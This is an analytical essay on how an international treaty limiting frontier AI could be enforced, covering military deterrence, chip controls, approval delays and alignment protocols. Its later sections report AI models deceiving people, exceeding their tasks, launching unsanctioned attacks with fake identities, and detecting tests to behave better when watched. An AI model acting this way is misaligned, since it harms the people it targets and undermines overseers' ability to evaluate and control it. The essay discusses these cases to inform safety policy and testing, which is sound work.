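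The member does not need the Council's permission to attack. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and publish what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not use the attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the Council reviews each attack afterwards.

Most arms control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think clear consequences deter better, and because a written rule can also set limits. They want the threat to restrain even leaders who believe superintelligence would be good for them. Inspections alone would not stop these leaders, who appear in the first column of the table.

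The legal basis is weak, however. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would arguably have consented to enforcement by joining, but non-members would not have.

The promise not to retaliate also looks unreliable. To keep it, a government whose data centre had just been bombed, perhaps with people inside, would have to accept that the attacker's evidence was credible and the strike proportionate, and it would probably dispute both.

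### Iraq and Iran

The precedents for Article XII come from disputes with much weaker states. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors eventually led to Operation Desert Fox, a bombing campaign in 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for nearly four years. In that time, other governments had to rely far more on guesswork about what Iraq was doing.

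Other states have tried most of the MIRI draft's measures against Iran. The Security Council imposed sanctions several times and lifted most of them after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later.

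Those attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Since then, Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade.

For a while in 2026 it seemed that inspectors would return to Iran. The country had been at war again, and in June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the fighting. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA then said inspections would go ahead. But in the quarter before its November board meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical obstacle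 prevented visits to the bombed sites, and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect. It raised the matter in a confidential report on 13 November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

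The 2025 attacks therefore removed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but outsiders now know far less about what is left. The same trade-off could be worse with AI. Inspectors might still find the uranium if they returned, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another site before an attack. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips needed for more training and might cause a valuable delay, but the model that caused the alarm could survive.

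### Deterrence between nuclear powers

Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think threats could still restrain them. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They might begin by secretly spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then missiles against data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

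MAIM resembles Article XII without the rest of the treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that it might arise without a plan, because states that fear a rival's AI have a reason to interfere with it. The paper adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the two work differently. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that nuclear deterrence relied on each side's ability to strike back, which made attacking first pointless. MAIM instead relies on the threat to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Events in Iran since then have made that comparison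 less encouraging.

Much of the criticism concerns what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies are automating research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps that were each too small to justify an attack. Foreign observers would also find it hard to tell how far the automation had gone.

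AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives examples of the mistakes this could cause. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was rushing to build superintelligence. Or they might miss a new method, much as DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that expected its rival to make the first kind of mistake might attack before the rival did.

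Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. They also cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The cyberattack comparison is not very convincing, because a power grid failure would be obvious, while a secret research programme might show no outward sign.

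Sabotage also might not work. MIRI argues that it would usually delay a project rather than end it, because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In strategy exercises described in the same essay, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

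Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They say that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have weak security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They may be right about the present, but if companies improved their defences until covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

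Mazarr would replace the threats with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also gather better intelligence about the other, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller also hope to deter conflict through resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly, so that neither country can suddenly dominate the other. Otherwise, the promises would be hard to keep.

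Resilience of this kind also conflicts with a treaty. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, but inspectors need states to declare it and concentrate it. A country that followed his advice would look much like one preparing to break out of the treaty.

A treaty could make the threat of sabotage more predictable by changing what triggers it. MIRI recommends setting the red lines at chip factories and large data centres, so that a state would cross them well before it built a dangerous system. An undeclared data centre or an expelled inspector is much clearer evidence than a guess about what a foreign model can do. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them.

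But bombing a nuclear power would risk nuclear war, even after a clear violation. Each rival would have to decide whether the hidden project was more dangerous than that risk, and the violator might bet that none of them would attack. Force is therefore a believable threat mainly against weaker states. Between the United States and China, the most believable penalty may be that the other side resumes its own programme. That would deter a government that preferred joint restraint to a race, but not one that expected to win.

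### States outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. In a separate essay, MIRI proposes addressing this problem with a mix of rewards for joining and penalties for staying out.

The main reward for joining is access to the members' data centres for permitted uses of AI. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. Without that help, small countries might stay out because monitoring is expensive and they have little intelligence capacity. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. The ban would shrink those countries' export markets and protect companies inside the treaty from competitors that spent nothing on safety.

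Denying chips to non-members would matter more than any of this. If China and the few countries that dominate the chip supply chain all took part, an outsider would have almost no chance of producing the best chips itself. Its existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also check how customers used data centres in the members' control, so an outsider could not rent access to chips there instead.

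The United States already uses controls like these against China and has begun to extend them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A treaty would require the two governments to enforce common controls against non-members while China was still trying to escape American ones. China would also have to stop its chipmakers from selling freely to non-members, just when those companies had begun to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. China would probably want easier access to American chips in return, and the United States could agree more safely if inspectors were watching how China used them.

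Chip controls would become less effective if non-members kept improving their algorithms. Suppose a country has a hundredth of the computation it needs to train a dangerous model. If better algorithms kept cutting the requirement by two-thirds each year, the country would have enough after a little over four years. It would probably take longer, because the historical rate reflects the work of researchers worldwide, and most of them would be in countries that had restricted their research.

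But some of those researchers might move, and even a few could help a foreign project a great deal. The MIRI draft forbids members from assisting banned research anywhere, and MIRI wants researchers who evade the ban by moving abroad to risk arrest. It would also fund safer research jobs for them. Funding jobs seems the better place to start, since many democracies would hesitate to arrest people for publishing papers that were legal where they wrote them.

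MIRI concludes that the treaty can work without universal membership. This is plausible for the many countries with few advanced chips, which would struggle to build a frontier system and could easily see what they lost by staying out. But the treaty needs the countries that already have a great many chips. MIRI accepts this, and would put trade pressure on them if the benefits of joining were not enough.

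### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer releases a model's parameters, often called weights, for download, people can copy and run the model without the developer's help. No treaty can undo such a release, because the copies remain even if the developer deletes the original or its government withdraws permission. Sanctions and military strikes do not help either, because there is no single site or owner to target.

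A non-member could also continue to train such a model. The MIRI draft caps further training of older models at about what 16 H100s could do in ten weeks, but the cap binds only members. A country that could never afford to train a frontier model from scratch might still improve somebody else's.

Chip controls would remain useful here, because running a model for a whole research programme takes far more hardware than running it for one person. A group with a single H100 could run gpt-oss-120B, but not thousands of copies working together to build better AI. A country with few chips would also find it expensive to run the largest models for many customers. This protection would weaken as models became more efficient, or as smaller ones became good enough to do useful AI research.

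A treaty could forbid companies in member states from releasing the weights of new models above some level of capability. This would not affect models whose weights are already public, or stop non-members from releasing their own. Companies that oppose the treaty would also have a reason to release the weights of their best models before it took effect, so governments might need to agree on a temporary ban while they negotiated the rest of the treaty.

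## Bureaucratic delay: its costs and benefits

Bureaucratic delay can increase or reduce the danger from AI, depending mostly on who has to wait. While governments negotiate a treaty, developers carry on without limits. Once the treaty is in force, slow approval of training runs holds developers back, but slow updating of the rules gives them more freedom every month, because better methods let them do more within the same limit.

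### Negotiating and ratifying

Arms control usually takes years. The American and Soviet governments negotiated START I on and off for nine years before they signed it, as Scher and colleagues note, which is longer than two presidential terms. After that comes ratification, and most treaties bind nobody until enough states have completed it:

| Treaty | First signed | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
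| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 months |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 months |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 3 years 4 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far |

The test ban has not entered into force because all 44 named states must ratify it. The United States and China signed it on the first day but have not ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. The INF Treaty needed only two ratifications. A treaty on frontier AI could likewise start with the United States and China and let other states join later. The MIRI draft has no article on ratification, so negotiators would have to decide which states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. They would also need a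 two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

A treaty can be somewhat useful before it takes effect. The nuclear test ban's preparatory commission has built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's tests. For an AI treaty, governments could start counting chips and testing monitoring equipment while lawyers negotiate the text.

Scher and colleagues sketch one hypothetical way to do this, without recommending it. In the first stage, the United States and China make a joint declaration and begin research on verification. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. They negotiate binding limits only in the third stage, and the limits take effect in the fourth. This lets some work begin now, when neither government wants a full treaty. But until the fourth stage, developers can train whatever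 they like, and the number of chips inspectors will have to find keeps growing. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities exist yet, but worry that governments will build some if the wait is long.

### The agencies behind the negotiators

Even two willing presidents would need officials who could turn an agreement into working rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to decide anything, and the people with the power cannot test models. The main bodies are roughly these:

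| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the Energy Department's nuclear security agency | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes in a network called CnAISDA |
| Security | National Security Agency; White House and civilian cyber offices | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
| Industry and standards | Commerce Department | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the state planning commission |
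| Rules for AI services | No settled owner | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Talks with the other side | Treasury and State Departments | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot license them and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In April, the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no exact counterpart, because CnAISDA is a network of institutes and does no testing of its own.

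American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the dialogue without technical experts who had any authority. That may be right, but a new president might have dropped a predecessor's project even if the staff had known the subject well.

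Asia Society expected the new process to take at least one to two years and to produce technical exchanges and modest confidence-building measures, not a single arms control treaty. The September summit has since added an incident channel, but it did not settle which agency in either country would judge a model. A treaty with inspectors, limits and penalties would surely take longer than those measures.

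### Two signatures for every monitored run

After ratification, it is the developers who wait. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run in the monitored range must first send the technical body a report containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and they have to be physically present at the site to check the code against the list of approved techniques. Either can refuse or demand changes. Once training has started, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

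Compulsory inspectors are normal within one country. American meat producers, for example, cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. But those inspectors all answer to one government, which can settle disagreements between them. The MIRI draft has no deadline for the two signatures, no duty to give reasons and no tie-breaker.

Suppose the Chinese inspector thinks an American company's training method differs from the one on the approved list, and the American inspector thinks it is the same. The technical body could clarify the list, but either government can veto its decision, and an appeal to the Executive Council would only return the dispute to the same two governments. Meanwhile, the chips reserved for the run are used for something else.

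Delays can also arise without honest disagreement. If Washington delayed a Chinese training run for a good reason, Beijing could delay several American ones in reply, and in a trade dispute either side might do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Inspectors also have an incentive to refuse runs, since their superiors will remember a bad run that they approved and will probably never hear about a good one that they refused.

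The projects in the queue would mostly be small. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes a single H100 about 2,800 hours, which cost less than $10,000 at typical 2025 rental prices. For a company training a model to read medical scans, a month's wait would probably cost more than the computation. The draft lets the technical body exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, or presume approval for them, though either government can veto an exemption. Negotiators could go further and make approval automatic after 30 days for runs near the bottom of the range that use only listed techniques. Runs close to the ban should still need both governments' signatures, because a developer could otherwise submit more applications than the inspectors could review in time, hoping that a dangerous one would be approved automatically.

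In a 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that disclosure is harder between rival countries than within one. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator and reasonably expect that they won't reach its competitors. The United States, however, would have to assume that anything it showed to a body with Chinese staff would reach China, where it might speed up a secret project. The MIRI draft makes disclosure to China certain, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments.

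Under a halt, the loss might be tolerable, since the approved runs are small and use known techniques. Under a conditional treaty, inspectors would examine the most valuable methods in the industry. Carlsmith suggests that the rivals could share their methods openly, which the leading country would strongly oppose, or approve nothing new. He also suggests that they might find more neutral evaluators, or use AI to check a safety case without revealing its contents. Until something like that works, approvals under a conditional treaty between the United States and China could take a long time even if every inspector acted in good faith.

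### A limit that loosens by itself

When officials are slow to update a compute threshold, the delay works in the developers' favour. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year. After two years, a developer can get from 10^24 FLOP what used to take

3 × 3 × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

and to hold capability constant, the treaty would have to cut the limit to

10^24 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

| Years since the limit was new | What 10^24 FLOP achieves used to take | Limit that holds capability constant |
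|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

By the fourth year, the outright ban would have to start at almost the same level where the MIRI draft now starts monitoring. The limit also begins to loosen when negotiators choose it, rather than when the treaty takes effect. If ratification took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the limit would be more than a hundred times looser by the time the treaty took effect.

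The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Carlsmith also uses. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. If it halves every 14 months, the right limit after two years would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If it halves every 5 months, the right limit would be about 3.6 × 10^22. So a treaty that followed the central estimate might by then be three times too strict or too lax.

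The study used models from 2012 to 2023, before AI systems did much AI research, and the rate could well be higher now. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, but this is an impression of overall progress, not a measurement of efficiency. A treaty would tend to lower the rate, because fewer people would be working on new methods, with fewer chips for experiments. The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits, which could partly replace guesswork with evidence. If this year's models are much better than last year's of the same size, the limit is out of date.

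Acting on that evidence is harder, because any lasting change needs the agreement of both governments. The draft schedules a review conference every three years. By the first one, a threefold improvement each year would have loosened the limit by a factor of 27. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

The Director-General's 30-day emergency changes are quicker. Ordinary progress would erode the limit by only about 9 percent in 30 days, so this power matters mainly after a sudden discovery. If researchers found another idea as important as the transformer, the Director-General could cut the limit sevenfold, from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the same day. But if one government wanted its companies to exploit the discovery, it would only have to refuse approval. The old limit would then return on day 31, after those companies had had a month to prepare. The draft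 leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue the order.

Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both governments agreed to lift it. This would give one official a great deal of power, and Scher and colleagues worry about overzealous officials who impose restrictions for little benefit. Less drastically, negotiators could write a yearly reduction into the treaty. Carlsmith similarly suggests limits on computation that tighten over time. The limits would then keep tightening even if the Council were deadlocked. But a fixed schedule would also keep tightening if the treaty had succeeded in slowing research, and could eventually forbid ordinary models without improving safety. Results from the technical body's tests could justify slowing the schedule.

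### What the time is for

Many supporters want a treaty in order to slow AI development, so they may see a benefit in the delay that has so far looked mostly like a defect. Carlsmith's case for restraint starts from the fact that safety work takes time. If developers don't have enough time before each new generation of AI, they may build something they cannot control. He hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow, but those systems would need time too.

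Waiting also has drawbacks. Carlsmith assumes that other existential threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, pose a risk of roughly 0.1 percent a year, and that a safe superintelligence might remove it. On that assumption, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Counting the people who would die before the benefits of AI reached them raises the threshold to nearly 1 percentage point.

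Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever remains. The first year removes 2 points and the eighth slightly less than 1. Waiting is worthwhile for seven years by the stricter test and for 29 by the looser one. The numbers are invented, but the early years are worth the most whenever the easy discoveries come first. At some point another year of waiting does more harm than good, which is why Carlsmith objects to keeping restrictions until somebody has a formal proof of safety or nearly every expert agrees.

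Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear that it would not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a halt would last for decades, since rivals cannot easily detect each other's secret work on algorithms, but thinks that a large coalition could delay dangerous systems for at least a few years. They disagree much less about a five-year halt than about a twenty-year one.

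The time gained by delay is wasted if safety researchers spend it waiting for approval. Carlsmith wants restrictions that leave room for alignment research on real AI systems. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory testing whether a new training method makes models more honest might need to get the method on the approved list and obtain both inspectors' signatures. The possible exemption for safety evaluations might not cover this work, because it involves training a model as well as evaluating it. Officials also could not exempt everything that a company called safety work, because a method that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more useful.

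### Anthropic's six weeks

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how little a delay can achieve when other work continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

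When the AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November.

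The number of days by which dangerous AI is postponed doesn't fully measure the benefit of the delay, because Anthropic mainly wanted a safer model and better protection against theft. If it gets both, the six-week delay was worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same date. Because that date barely changes, the company also gives up little of its position in research, though the later release may reduce its sales.

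Amodei also proposed a waiting period before companies use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He suggested 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement, and Anthropic will try 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
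| Waiting 14 days before each new model does AI research | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Waiting 60 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

Repeated waiting has a larger effect because each wait slows the work that leads to the next AI model. The effect is still modest, since researchers meanwhile use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All three results come from the same model, so they do not confirm one another, and Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain. But even 126 days is far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

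### Whom the delay binds

In Carlsmith's example, two countries might build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A delay that binds both countries therefore lowers the risk from 50 percent to 10, while a delay that binds only the first country and lets its rival win raises it from 50 percent to 60.

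People inside the industry describe the same difficulty. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns by individual companies were a good first step. He also wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and for companies to use the time for preventative controls that still seemed to be missing.

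A treaty does not automatically meet that standard. Only developers who declare their data centres have to wait for approval, so each extra month of delay makes hiding a project more attractive. Even someone who cares only about safety therefore has a good reason to approve harmless training runs quickly.

No one is bound during the negotiations, and supporters of slower development disagree about what to do in the meantime. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume slowly if China seems determined to race anyway. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Asia Society expected talks on something much looser than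 a treaty to take one to two years. An American pause throughout the talks would probably use up the whole lead before there was anything to sign. A joint freeze would avoid this, but the two countries would need some of the treaty's inspections before they had agreed on the treaty.

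## What a half-effective alignment protocol is

Slower development makes AI safer only if developers use the time to find and fix problems. An alignment protocol would require them to do so, through tests, training rules and approval steps. The main treaty drafts leave most of the details open, but AI companies already have such procedures, and an international body could build on them.

A protocol's effectiveness, or e for short, is the share of existential risk that it removes where developers follow it:

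e = 1 − (risk with the protocol ÷ risk without it)

A half-effective protocol has an e of one half. What that means in practice depends on how the protocol fails, and a protocol with several steps can fail in several ways.

### From the training plan to incident reports

The body could take each developer through five steps:

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submits a plan before training | Weak security, risky methods, no rule for when to stop | Abilities that nobody expected |
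| Testers examine the model at set points | Dangerous skills and open misbehaviour | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Outside experts review a safety case | Gaps between the evidence and the claim of safety | Mistakes that the developer and the reviewers share |
| The body approves the project, orders changes or stops it | A company that wants to go ahead despite bad results | Danger that never showed up in the evidence |
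| The developer reports incidents after release | Failures that appear only in wide use | Failures that nobody notices, or that leave no chance to respond |

The plan should list the test results that would make the developer stop, because promising to stop is easier before the company has paid for the training. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes a similar promise to have safeguards in place during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if it never plans to release the model.

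OpenAI had to apply this rule in 2026. In August it said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rule therefore restricted work while the evidence was still unclear, as a treaty's rule would need to.

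But OpenAI wrote that rule and decides how to interpret it. The company also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A treaty would need one definition for every developer.

Testers would have to examine a model before the company's own staff use it, as well as before release, because staff may let it write code and run experiments on the company's systems long before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block Astra and similar models from internal use.

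Alignment tests look at what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies or exceeds its instructions to finish a task. Capability tests look at what it can do, and they are most informative when the model does badly. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model without a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well on the test is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions correctly but be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti gives the example of a randomised trial that would check whether non-experts could make one with the model's help. As models improve, fewer of them fail the easy tests, so officials will need more slow, expensive tests like this one.

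After the tests, the developer would write a safety case. It might argue that its staff can safely use a new model to write software because the model rarely tries to sabotage code, a second AI system catches most attempts, and engineers can undo the rest. Outside reviewers could challenge each part of the argument. They might ask whether the second system would notice sabotage by a much more capable model. Their review would be more demanding than reading a list of test scores, but the developer writes the case and supplies most of the evidence, so a persuasive case may still be wrong.

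*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the way AI developers and researchers have adopted safety cases, which other industries have used for much longer. It argues that a safety case should be a framework for thinking about a system's safety from development until after deployment. Its worked example covers two hazards. One is a model helping people with weapons of mass destruction, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Deceptive alignment is especially hard to handle in a safety case because a deceptive model and an honest one could produce the same test results.

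Companies now decide whether to approve, change or stop a project. At OpenAI, a group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. A treaty would give the final decision to the international body or, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, to a network of safety institutes.

Ordering a developer to change a model creates its own risk, because the developer can keep adjusting the model until it passes. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in five. If a developer submits five dangerous versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. The body would therefore have to count attempts and keep some of its tests secret.

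Incident reporting is the only step that deals with what the others missed. It needs to begin before release, since models can also do harm during development and testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own evaluations. The duty to report should therefore cover testers as well as developers.

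### What the tests of Astra found

There is some evidence that alignment tests can change a company's plans. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns researchers had raised during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), so part of the problem was closely related to what made it useful.

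The tests distinguished a worse model from its predecessors, and OpenAI acted on the result even though some users promised to switch to a competitor. This is good evidence that such tests can catch a worse model, but very weak evidence of how often they miss one, because nobody can work out a test's miss rate from a case in which it worked. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, since its competitors may not behave as well.

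GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI had already released, is a less reassuring case. On the same day, the AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better when the consequences were real. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

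A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. To measure this, a second model reads the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that in one contrived test Astra reasoned about its grading at least half the time. The critique suggests that the real figure is higher and that Astra may sometimes choose not to write these thoughts down. This is speculation, but reading the chain of thought alone could hardly rule it out.

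Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks. Testers will measure a rate of 1 percent if it detects half of the tests, and zero if it detects all of them. More realistic tests help, and some AI models of late 2025 did little better than chance at telling realistic coding tests from ordinary work. But testers would have to keep improving their tests as models got better at detecting them.

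Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Scholefield and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which 33 countries contributed, for the point that nobody across the field knows how to make evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. That is, a test may not measure what it is supposed to measure, it may give a different result when testers reword a prompt, and no set of tests covers every way in which AI could do harm.

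### Why nobody can measure the figure

Even much better tests would not produce a value for e. Medical researchers can measure a vaccine's effectiveness with a formula like the one for e, because they can count infections among people with and without the vaccine. Nobody can do the same for existential disasters, because none has happened and there is no second world without the protocol to compare with this one.

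Engineers sometimes estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has seen. For a nuclear reactor, they can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, which have failed many times. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be its rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without misbehaving. If its true rate of misbehaviour were one in 1,000, it would do this only about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so testers could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But a model that performed a million tasks a day could still misbehave hundreds of times a day.

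Converting that rate into a chance of extinction also requires knowing how often such misbehaviour leads to a loss of control and how often people could recover. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. These assumptions will fail most badly for future systems, because a superintelligence would have abilities that no tested model has and might get opportunities that no tester would dare to offer.

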